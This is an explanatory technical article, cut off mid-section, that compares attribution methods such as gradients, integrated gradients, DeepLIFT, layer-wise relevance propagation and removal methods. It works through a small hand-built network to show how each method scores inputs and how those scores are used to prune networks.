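# Estimating which inputs drive a neural network's output, and using the estimates to prune it

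## What does it mean for an input to drive a network's output?

Attribution methods score how much each input variable, such as a pixel in a picture, a column in a table or a token (word piece) in a text, contributed to a trained neural network's output. Climate scientists, for example, have used these scores to check whether a network that counts atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of water vapour, relies on the winds associated with those rivers. Engineers use nearly the same calculation to score the network's internal parts and decide which ones they can delete. This deletion, called pruning, is meant to produce a smaller and faster network that still performs its task.

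Researchers who estimate which inputs drive an output and researchers who prune networks both speak of finding what is "important". The word can refer to at least three quantities: how much the output responds to a small change in an input, how much of the current output the input accounts for, and how much performance the network loses if the input is permanently removed. An input can rank highest on one of these measures and lowest on another.

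### A network small enough to work by hand

A network has layers of hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer combines the hidden values into an output score, or into one score per category if the network classifies images.

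Training sets the network's weights. Each step runs an example through the network (the forward pass), uses a loss function to measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many examples, the weights are fixed. Attribution usually starts then, with the trained network and a particular input.

The following network has three inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its weights were chosen to keep the arithmetic short, not learned by training.

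h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 2)  
h2 = ReLU(0.5·x2 + 0.1·x3)  
y = 2·h1 + h2

For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum inside h1 is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1. The sum inside h2 is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the output is 2·1 + 0.6 = 2.6. For the input (0, 0, 0), the sum inside h1 is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The sum inside h2 is 0, so the output is 0.

The unit h1 behaves almost like a logical "and". It stays off when only x1 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, because its sum is 2 − 2 = 0. It also stays off when only x2 is 1, because the sum is −1. It switches on when both are 1. The input x3 reaches the output through a single weak connection.

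Real networks are larger and have many more layers, so they need more memory and computation, which makes pruning attractive. VGG-16, an older image classifier often used as a test case in pruning research, has about 138 million weights and biases and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019).

### The response to a small change

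The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly while the others stay fixed. At (1, 1, 1) both hidden units are on. Raising x1 by 0.01 raises the sum inside h1 by 0.02 and the output by 0.04, so the gradient for x1 is 4. The input x2 acts through both units, so its gradient is 2·1 + 0.5 = 2.5. For x3 the gradient is 0.1. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes all three gradients. The gradient is popular largely because this takes little computation.

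A gradient holds only near the point where it is computed. At (0, 0, 0), the sum inside h1 is −2, so a slight increase in x1 does not change the output, and the gradient for x1 is 0. Gradients also don't divide the output into shares, since the earlier gradient of 4 for x1 is larger than the entire output of 2.6.

The units show why. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) points out that a gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution is measured in units of output. If x1 were a length in metres and an engineer rewrote the network to take centimetres, the gradient would become 100 times smaller, but every prediction would stay the same.

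Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with the function sin(a) + cos(b) at the point where a and b are both zero. The output there is 0 + 1 = 1, so b contributes all of it. But the output is more sensitive to a. A small change in a changes the output by about the same amount, because the slope of the sine at zero is 1, while a small change in b barely changes it, because the slope of the cosine at zero is 0.

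Crediting b with 1, however, assumes that we are comparing the output with zero. A very common choice is to compare it with the output at the all-zero input instead. The example uses that same input, so the difference is zero and there is nothing to attribute.

### The share of an output

Measuring how much of an output an input accounts for requires a baseline, a value that stands for the input being absent. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image. Most methods subtract the network's output on the baseline from its output on the actual input, and divide the difference among the inputs. If the scores add up to exactly that difference, the method satisfies completeness.

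In the small network with an all-zero baseline, the amount to divide is 2.6 − 0 = 2.6. Of this, 0.6 arrives through h2 and clearly splits into 0.5 for x2 and 0.1 for x3. The other 2.0 arrives through h1, which neither x1 nor x2 can switch on alone. One could give each of them half, weight them by their connections, or give each the full 2.0 because h1 is off without it, which gives up completeness. The network's connections are fully known, but they don't determine which split to use, so any method has to add a rule. This is why Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

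The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the average example in some dataset is (0.5, 1, 1), and we use it as the baseline. Then h1 is off, h2 is 0.6 and the baseline output is 0.6, which leaves 2.0 to divide among the inputs. Only x1 differs from its baseline value, so x1 receives all of it and x2 receives nothing, although with the zero baseline 0.5 was clearly due to x2, and arguably more. Each result is correct for its baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses zero unless otherwise specified, because people typically regard it as neutral. That seems fair for images, where zero means a blank image, but less so for temperatures in degrees Celsius, where zero means cold weather.

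Nothing in this bookkeeping makes a score a causal effect in the world outside the network, a reading that needs assumptions of its own.

### The performance lost when an input is gone

Nothing so far depends on the correct answer. An input can contribute a lot to an output by pushing it in the wrong direction, and the network would then do better without that input. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) therefore bases importance on predictive power, so an input is important if the network performs worse without it. Measuring this requires a loss function and a set of examples with known answers.

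This quantity and the previous one are related, since one can estimate both by removing inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes removal methods by three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to condense the results into one score per input. The score is a share of the output if the method measures the prediction, and a share of the performance if it measures the loss.

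"Gone" is also ambiguous. An analyst can withhold the input from the trained network or train a new network without it. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* gives a standard method for each. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so that its values no longer match their examples, and records how much the loss rises. Leaving one feature out means retraining without it and comparing the losses.

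The small network shows how much the effect of setting an input to zero can differ from the permanent loss from removing it. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in all the data, say because two columns of a table record the same thing. If an engineer keeps the network and sets x1 to zero, the output at (1, 1, 1) falls from 2.6 to 0.6. But a network without x1 could learn h1 = ReLU(3·x2 − 2) and match the old output on every example in the data. The permanent loss is then zero, even though x1 has the largest gradient of the three inputs.

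The size of an input's weight is also a poor guide to how much the input drives the output. In *Skeletonization*, the 1988 paper that introduced relevance scores for trimming networks, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on four inputs. Input A predicted the answer perfectly, so the network needed nothing else. Input C had a correlation of only 0.2 with the answer, but training still gave it a weight of 0.83, compared with 3.15 for A. They found that removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing C raised it by 0.06. The weights reflected the statistics of the data, including those the network didn't need.

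### One example or many

A local score measures how much an input drives the network's output on one example, and a global score summarises this over many examples. A doctor who wants to know why a network flagged a particular scan needs a local score. An engineer pruning a network needs a global score, because removing part of the network will affect how it processes every future input. Researchers often average local scores to get a global one, and the average can be quite different from any of the local scores.

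Suppose the small network is run on ten examples, one at (1, 1, 1) and nine at (0.4, 1, 1). In the nine, the sum inside h1 is 0.8 + 1 − 2 = −0.2, so h1 is off and the gradient for x1 is 0, while x2 keeps a gradient of 0.5 through h2. Averaged over all ten, the gradient is 0.4 for x1 and 0.7 for x2, even though at (1, 1, 1) x1 has the larger gradient, 4 compared with 2.5. Pruning inputs by their average gradient therefore assumes that the rare example matters little. If scores can be negative, averaging can also hide an input's effect, because an input that raises the output in half the examples and lowers it in the other half can have an average score of zero.

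The result therefore depends partly on which examples are chosen. *AICO* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for input importance, states that its scores are relative to a particular group of examples and a particular way of masking the input.

### What pruning removes

Trained networks tend to have unnecessary parts, because extra weights make training easier but many become redundant afterward. Yeom and colleagues add two more practical reasons: some parts are inactive after training, and a user may need only two of a network's ten possible outputs.

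There are three kinds of thing to remove, and Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey that draws on more than 300 papers, describe them as operations on the tables of weights between layers. For the first layer of the small network the table looks like this:

| | from x1 | from x2 | from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| into h1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| into h2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

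Removing an input deletes a column of the weight table, while removing a hidden unit deletes a row and the unit's connection to the output. Removing a single weight sets one cell to zero and leaves the table the same size. Engineers call the removal of whole units structured pruning and the removal of scattered single weights unstructured pruning. In larger networks, a unit may be an image filter, which detects one small pattern anywhere in a picture, or an attention head, which carries information between positions in a text. Sparsity is the share of weights or units removed.

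At (1, 1, 1), the network outputs 2.6. Deleting x3 lowers the output to 2.5, while deleting the whole unit h2 instead lowers it to 2.0. Setting only the weight from x2 into h1 to zero lowers it to 0.6, because h1 then fails to switch on. That weight is of middling size, so its size alone doesn't show that removing it lowers the output more than deleting an entire unit.

### The top of the ranking and the bottom

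Attribution came into pruning partly as a by-product. A method that works backwards from the output to the inputs has to pass through every layer, so it also gives every hidden unit a score. Yeom and colleagues saw these scores as "a natural candidate to be used as pruning criterion". The same ranking of units can therefore be used to explain a network, by looking at the highest scores, or to prune it, by removing the units with the lowest.

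Explaining a prediction and pruning a network rely on different ends of a ranking of inputs or units by score. An explanation is wrong if the highest-scoring pixels of a picture are the wrong ones, but the order among the thousands of background pixels hardly matters. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring units first, so giving a vital unit a low score can ruin the network. The order among the best units doesn't matter as long as none of them falls below the cut.

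The two interests can differ with only three inputs. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) ranks the inputs x1, x2, x3. Ranking them by how much the output falls when each is set to zero on its own gives x2, x1, x3, with falls of 2.5, 2.0 and 0.1. An engineer who has to drop one input would drop x3 under either ranking, but someone who wants to know which input drove the output most gets x1 from the first and x2 from the second.

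So agreement at the bottom of the ranking is no evidence about the top. Conversely, the settings that explain best do not always prune best, as *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) found by tuning attribution methods specifically for pruning. The bottom of the ranking also needs a definition, since a negative score marks a part that works against the output. The paper got its highest pruning rates by first deleting the parts with scores near zero, whether positive or negative.

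A ranking can correctly identify the most important part of a network but be useless for finding the least important parts, as happened in a recent language-model experiment. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored the 336 attention heads of a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each head's score was how much worse the model predicted certain target tokens when that head's output was replaced by its average. When the targets were the tokens of the final answer, one head took about 97% of the total score and the rest were ranked almost arbitrarily, because the written reasoning already contains the answer and leaves almost nothing to predict. The same head came first when the targets were the tokens of the reasoning. But after the 40 lowest-ranked heads were deleted, the model's accuracy on grade-school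 math problems was 27.6 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one.

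## How are contributions computed by working backwards through the network?

A backward method runs an example through the trained network, stores the value of every hidden unit, and then carries a number from the output back to the inputs, one layer at a time. The methods differ in how they scale or split that number at each unit. On the small network, whose output at (1, 1, 1) is 2.6, this choice moves the score of x1 between 1.33 and 4. With an all-zero baseline for the methods that need one, the scores and costs are:

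| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | not a total | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 2.6 | usually 20 to 300 of each |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| LRP, basic rule | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 6.6, plus −4 for the bias | 1 forward, 1 backward |
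| LRP, positive-only rule | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

The gradients at (1, 1, 1), written ∂y/∂xi for input xi, are the 4, 2.5 and 0.1 found earlier. The backward pass that computes them starts with 1 at the output and multiplies it by each weight on the way back to the inputs. A ReLU passes the number on if its unit is on and replaces it with 0 if the unit is off. For example, h1 receives 2, and multiplying that by x1's weight of 2 gives 4.

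Multiplying each gradient by the input's value, xi · ∂y/∂xi, converts a rate into an amount of output. This works perfectly for a linear model, whose output is a sum of weights times values. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, takes each term of that sum as its input's contribution. In the small network every input is 1, so the scores stay at 4, 2.5 and 0.1. They add up to 6.6, which is 4 more than the output, because gradient times input leaves out the constant −2 inside h1. That constant reaches the output with a weight of 2 and lowers it by 4.

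The constant also makes the scores jump. At (1, 0, 1) the sum inside h1 is exactly 0, so h1 is off and x1 scores 0. If x2 rises to 0.01, h1 barely switches on and the output goes from 0.1 to 0.125, but the score of x1 jumps from 0 to 4. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, saw the same kind of jump in a network they had trained to recognise two short patterns in simulated DNA. Gradient times input rose abruptly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern well enough, and then hardly distinguished good matches from better ones. It also gave some weak matches far too much credit.

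Saturation causes the opposite error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods assign x a contribution of 0, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Gradients get noisier as networks get deeper, and can change erratically between inputs that look almost the same. This effect is called gradient shattering. A heatmap of pixel gradients then looks speckled even when the network's prediction is stable.

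### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input travelled:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

Along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), every input equals α. The sum inside h1 is 3α − 2, so h1 is off for the first two thirds of the path and on for the last third.

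x1: 4 · 1/3 = 1.33  
x2: 0.5 + 2 · 1/3 = 1.17  
x3: 0.1

These add up to 2.6. Completeness always holds for integrated gradients, since adding up the gradient along a path gives the total change in the output. The method also handles the saturated function. Between 0 and 2, the function's gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x the full score of 1.

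A computer has to approximate the integral using a finite number of points. With ten points, at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, h1 is on at four of them, so x1 gets 1.6 and the contributions add up to 3.0. With 100 points, x1 gets 1.36 and the total is 2.64. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the change in output and adding points if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the change in output, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Integrated gradients therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a single gradient.

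The straight line is also a choice. Suppose we instead raise x1 from 0 to 1 first, then x2, then x3. Raising x1 alone never switches h1 on, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 2.5. If x2 goes first, x1 gets 2.0 and x2 gets 0.5. Both results satisfy completeness. Averaging the scores over all such orders gives the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by symmetry, proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

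Those axioms are not obviously ones we have to accept. For the function min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one to the other is "somewhat subjective". The baseline matters at least as much as the path. With the earlier baseline of (0.5, 1, 1), x2 got no credit.

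### Comparing each unit with its reference value

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, gets a similar effect without walking along a path. It runs the network on a reference input (their word for the baseline) as well as on the actual one, and records how far each unit moved between the two. Where the gradient method would use the slope of a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses a ratio of differences:

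m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the sum inside the unit)

The sum inside h1 rises by 3, from −2 to 1, while the unit's output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in the sum is 1/3. In h2, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 0.6, so the ratio is 1.

x1: 2 · 1/3 · 2 = 1.33  
x2: 2 · 1/3 · 1 + 0.5 = 1.17  
x3: 0.1

DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients here because the network has only one hidden layer. When the inputs feed a ReLU directly, its average slope along a straight line is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. With more layers, the two methods can give different results. DeepLIFT takes much less computation, though, because it needs only one backward pass and can reuse the reference run for every example that shares the reference.

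The Rescale rule works poorly when positive and negative influences cancel inside a unit. For example, a network can compute min(i1, i2) as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2), but the rule credits only the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative influences separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In this example, RevealCancel gives the two inputs equal credit.

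"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" compared the rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to make a network read one digit as another. Of the backward methods tested, RevealCancel was best at choosing which pixels to erase. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation and thresholds rarely matter on such simple images. However, RevealCancel can give credit to noise that never switches a unit on. On the DNA network, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer after them gave cleaner scores.

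### Sharing out the output score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which starts from the output score itself and calls it relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units and inputs that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If ai is the value of unit i, wij its weight into unit j, bj the bias of j and zj = Σi ai·wij + bj the sum inside j, then the basic rule is:

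Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj) · Rj

At (1, 1, 1) the output starts with 2.6 and passes 2.0 to h1 and 0.6 to h2. The sum inside h1 is 1, made up of 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −2 from the bias. The shares of h1's relevance are therefore:

x1: 2/1 · 2.0 = 4  
x2: 1/1 · 2.0 = 2  
bias: −2/1 · 2.0 = −4

From h2, x2 gets another 0.5 and x3 gets 0.1. The relevance adds up to 2.6 at every layer if we count the bias as a separate input. LRP's proponents call this property conservation. It resembles completeness, but it applies at each layer, and the scores add up to the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline output. Without the bias, the inputs' scores add up to 6.6. Samek and colleagues accordingly describe conservation as approximate in practice.

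Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, without LRP's adjustments for numerical stability, its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. The basic rule's scores therefore have the same jumps and noise.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zj:

Ri = Σj (ai·wij / (zj + ε·sign(zj))) · Rj

This matters where large contributions nearly cancel. At (1, 0.01, 1), the sum inside h1 is 0.01 and its relevance is only 0.02, but the basic rule multiplies that relevance by 2/0.01 = 200 and gives x1 a score of 4. With ε = 0.25 inside h1 (a large value, for illustration), x1 scores about 0.15. At (1, 1, 1), the same ε only lowers x1's score from 4 to 3.2. The lost relevance goes to ε, so the scores are more stable but relevance is no longer fully conserved.

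The positive-only rule, which the literature calls LRP-α1β0, ignores every negative contribution. Writing (·)⁺ for the positive part of a number:

Ri = Σj ((ai·wij)⁺ / Σk (ak·wkj)⁺) · Rj

Inside h1 the positive contributions are 2 and 1. The bias is negative, so it drops out.

x1: 2/3 · 2.0 = 1.33  
x2: 1/3 · 2.0 + 0.5/0.6 · 0.6 = 1.17  
x3: 0.1/0.6 · 0.6 = 0.1

These match integrated gradients here, and the sum is 2.6. The rule also removes the jump, since x1's score is only about 0.02 at (1, 0.01, 1). Yeom and colleagues chose the rule for pruning partly because its scores change less abruptly than a gradient when the reference samples change.

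However, the positive-only rule cannot identify inputs that lower the output. Suppose x3 had a weight of −0.1 into h2, which would lower the output to 2.4. Integrated gradients would give x3 a score of −0.1. The positive-only rule would give x3 a score of 0 and lower x2's score to 1.07, as if x2 had contributed less.

The gamma rule multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule, and the result approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. With γ = 1, the relevance of 2.0 at h1 splits into 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the bias.

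Conservation does little to narrow this choice. Samek and colleagues list a "flat" rule that gives every input of a layer an equal share whatever its value or weight, and this rule also conserves relevance. Even the bias of h1 can be handled in several ways that conserve relevance. Spreading its −4 evenly over x1 and x2, for example, gives x1 a total of 2.0 and x2 a total of 0.5. The rules do have some theoretical basis, since Samek and colleagues show that most of them amount to approximating each unit by a straight line around a reference point, with a different point for each rule. An LRP user therefore in effect chooses a baseline for every layer instead of one for the whole network.

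In practice, people use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule near the output and rules that favour positive contributions in convolutional layers, where the basic rule becomes noisy. Hatefi and colleagues instead divided each network into four groups of layers and searched for the rules that worked best in each group. Such tuning can help, but two careful analysts who choose different rules may get different scores from the same network and example.

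### Two networks, one function

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They hold that two networks with the same output for every input should give their inputs the same scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients have it, and so does integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and LRP don't. Their example is a pair of networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))  
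g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. At (3, 1) both outputs are 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 in either network. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores in f, where the constant −1 is in the last unit and halves both inputs' contributions. In g the constant is on the branch from x1, so it reduces only x1's contribution, and the scores are 2 and −1. A version of LRP that leaves the biases out of its denominators gives the same scores as DeepLIFT in both networks.

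Training can produce either f or g depending on its random start, so an analyst could draw different conclusions about the inputs even though the two networks always make the same predictions. This is a serious problem for explaining predictions. It matters less for pruning, where the engineer wants to score the internal parts. Those parts differ between f and g, so their scores need not match.

Canonisation removes some of these differences. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) defines it as replacing a network with another that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause trouble for the attribution method. The usual culprit is batch normalisation, a layer that stabilises training by standardising the values passing through it. After training it uses a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, as *Breaking Batch Normalization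 for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains, together with a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (input − μ)/σ + β

This only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so a neighbouring linear layer can absorb it. Suppose the network computed the sum inside h1 in two steps, first computing 4·x1 + 2·x2 + 1, then subtracting 5 and dividing by 2. The result is still 2·x1 + x2 − 2, but the first step has a positive bias of 1. If the positive-only rule counts biases among the contributions, it divides the relevance of 2.0 in the proportions 4, 2 and 1, and x1 gets 1.14 instead of 1.33. Merging the two steps before running LRP restores 1.33.

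Tools such as Zennit, an LRP library described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), do this merging automatically. Simple merging fails for DenseNet, an image network that puts a non-linear function between the normalisation and the next linear layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) reports that the object detector YOLOv6 contains normalisation layers with no adjacent linear layer. Canonisation also doesn't reconcile f and g, which have no normalisation layer to merge. It makes LRP consistent only across certain known rewritings of a network, which is much weaker than implementation invariance.

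### What transformers need

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, contains operations that the rules above don't cover. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The attention step compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. With Q, K and V for the tables of queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a key:

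A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)  
O = A·V

The softmax function produces the attention weights. Normalisation layers rescale each token's numbers to a standard size using a mean and spread computed from the current input, so they can't be merged into neighbouring layers.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the main objection to reading the attention weights A as scores, which is that quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add that the weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain, and that they leave out the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge.

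Gradient times input does badly here too, and *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input assigns a score of 2 to each factor and so counts the product twice. Normalisation instead makes the scores passing through the layer add up to roughly zero, because doubling all of a token's numbers leaves the normalised result practically unchanged.

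AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, has a separate rule for each operation. For a product, it gives half the relevance to each factor, so the weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 get 1 each. For normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. (A direct linear approximation would lose over 99% of the relevance to a bias term.) For softmax, with inputs xi, outputs si and relevance Ri arriving at each output, it uses:

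new Ri = xi · (Ri − si · Σj Rj)

Softmax turns two comparison scores of 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score gets 1 · (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 is lost to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by arguing that softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They found that most earlier variants, which enforced strict conservation at this step, could become numerically unstable.

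The method in *XAI for Transformers* avoids the issue by holding the attention weights fixed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that relevance then travels only through the values, whereas AttnLRP also sends it through the softmax to the queries and keys. With fixed weights, a token gets credit for the information it supplied but not for directing attention to another token.

To test the scores, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant token and once from the least relevant. The more the two runs differ in their effect on the output, the better the ranking. On next-word prediction with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for fixed attention weights, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. A method that combines attention weights with gradients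 came fairly close, at 9.79.

On an image transformer, the choice of rule in the ordinary linear layers mattered more than the treatment of attention. With attention weights held fixed, the score was 2.53 using the epsilon rule and 6.06 using the gamma rule. AttnLRP with the gamma rule scored 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues say that γ still needs adjusting for such models. On a question-answering task with the language model Mixtral, AttnLRP's top-scoring token fell inside the correct answer 96% of the time. But its positive scores overlapped with the answer less than those of AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time (0.72 compared with 0.83).

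AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", AttnLRP picked out a neuron that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that these neurons can steer the output, but it is weaker evidence that the first neuron was necessary for the answer "Arctic", because the researchers changed both at once.

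### Work since 2025

Researchers have since found more places where LRP fails to conserve relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions of LRP applied its rules inside the attention blocks but not the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) finds that existing versions also break conservation by ignoring the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents token order.

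Other work makes LRP easier to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient, so standard software can compute it in a single backward pass. The paper then averages the absolute values of the scores over many examples to get a global score, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to avoid the need for new code for each architecture. It follows the graph of elementary operations that the software already builds for computing gradients, and processes each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

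LRP takes little compute, so researchers have been able to try it on realistic inputs. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why language models fail on standard benchmarks. They explained the difference between the wrong token's score and that of a correct alternative, which removes whatever supports both tokens equally. Inputs in their agent benchmark averaged 12,374 tokens, so removing one token at a time would take over 12,000 forward passes per failure on average.

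To find the pair of tokens, Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token where the model went wrong, and required that replacing it with the alternative put the model back on a correct path. They found a clean pair in only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and the scores were informative in only some of those cases. A looser requirement would admit more failures but make it less clear what the scores explain.

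Two further papers use relevance to change a model's behavior. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes LRP scores while a model that handles both images and text is running, to try to reduce made-up answers. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, extend AttnLRP's product rule to weights. A linear layer multiplies activations by weights, so they give half the relevance to each. They then limit how much the highest-scoring weights can change while the model learns a new task, and report that it forgets less of the old one.

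This gives every weight a score, which unstructured pruning requires. But the halving repeats at each layer. In a plain chain of ten linear layers without biases, the weights nearest the output would share half of the relevance and those nearest the input about a thousandth. An engineer who ranked all the weights in one list without correcting for this would delete mostly from the early layers.

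## How are contributions measured by removing or replacing inputs?

Removal methods run the network on altered copies of an input and record how the output changes. They don't need the network's weights, so they work on any model, but every altered copy takes another run. The main methods differ in what they remove, what they put in its place and how they combine the results:

| Method | What it removes | Usual replacement | What it averages | Runs of the network |
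|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | one patch or input at a time | zero, grey or random pixels | nothing | one per patch, plus one |
| Permutation importance | one column of a dataset | the same column's values from other examples | the loss over the dataset | the whole dataset once per shuffled column, plus once |
| LIME | random sets of words or image regions | deletion or grey | a weighted linear fit over the sets | often thousands |
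| Shapley values | every possible set of inputs | a baseline or values from the data | an input's effect when added, over all orders | 2ⁿ for n inputs, or fewer with sampling |

With three inputs there are only eight ways to keep some and set the rest to zero, so we can list every output of the small network at (1, 1, 1):

| Inputs kept | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
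| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

If zi is 1 when we keep xi and 0 when we remove it, one formula reproduces all eight outputs:

y = 2·z1·z2 + 0.5·z2 + 0.1·z3

The first term comes from h1, which needs both x1 and x2. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on whether the other is present.

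### Removing one input at a time

In the table, setting x1, x2 or x3 to zero on its own lowers the output by 2.0, 2.5 and 0.1 respectively. Measuring this takes four runs, one with the full input and one for each removal. The falls add up to 4.6, which is 2.0 too much, because removing either x1 or x2 switches h1 off, so each gets full credit for h1's effect. A unit that switches on when either of two inputs is present causes the opposite error. When both are present, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

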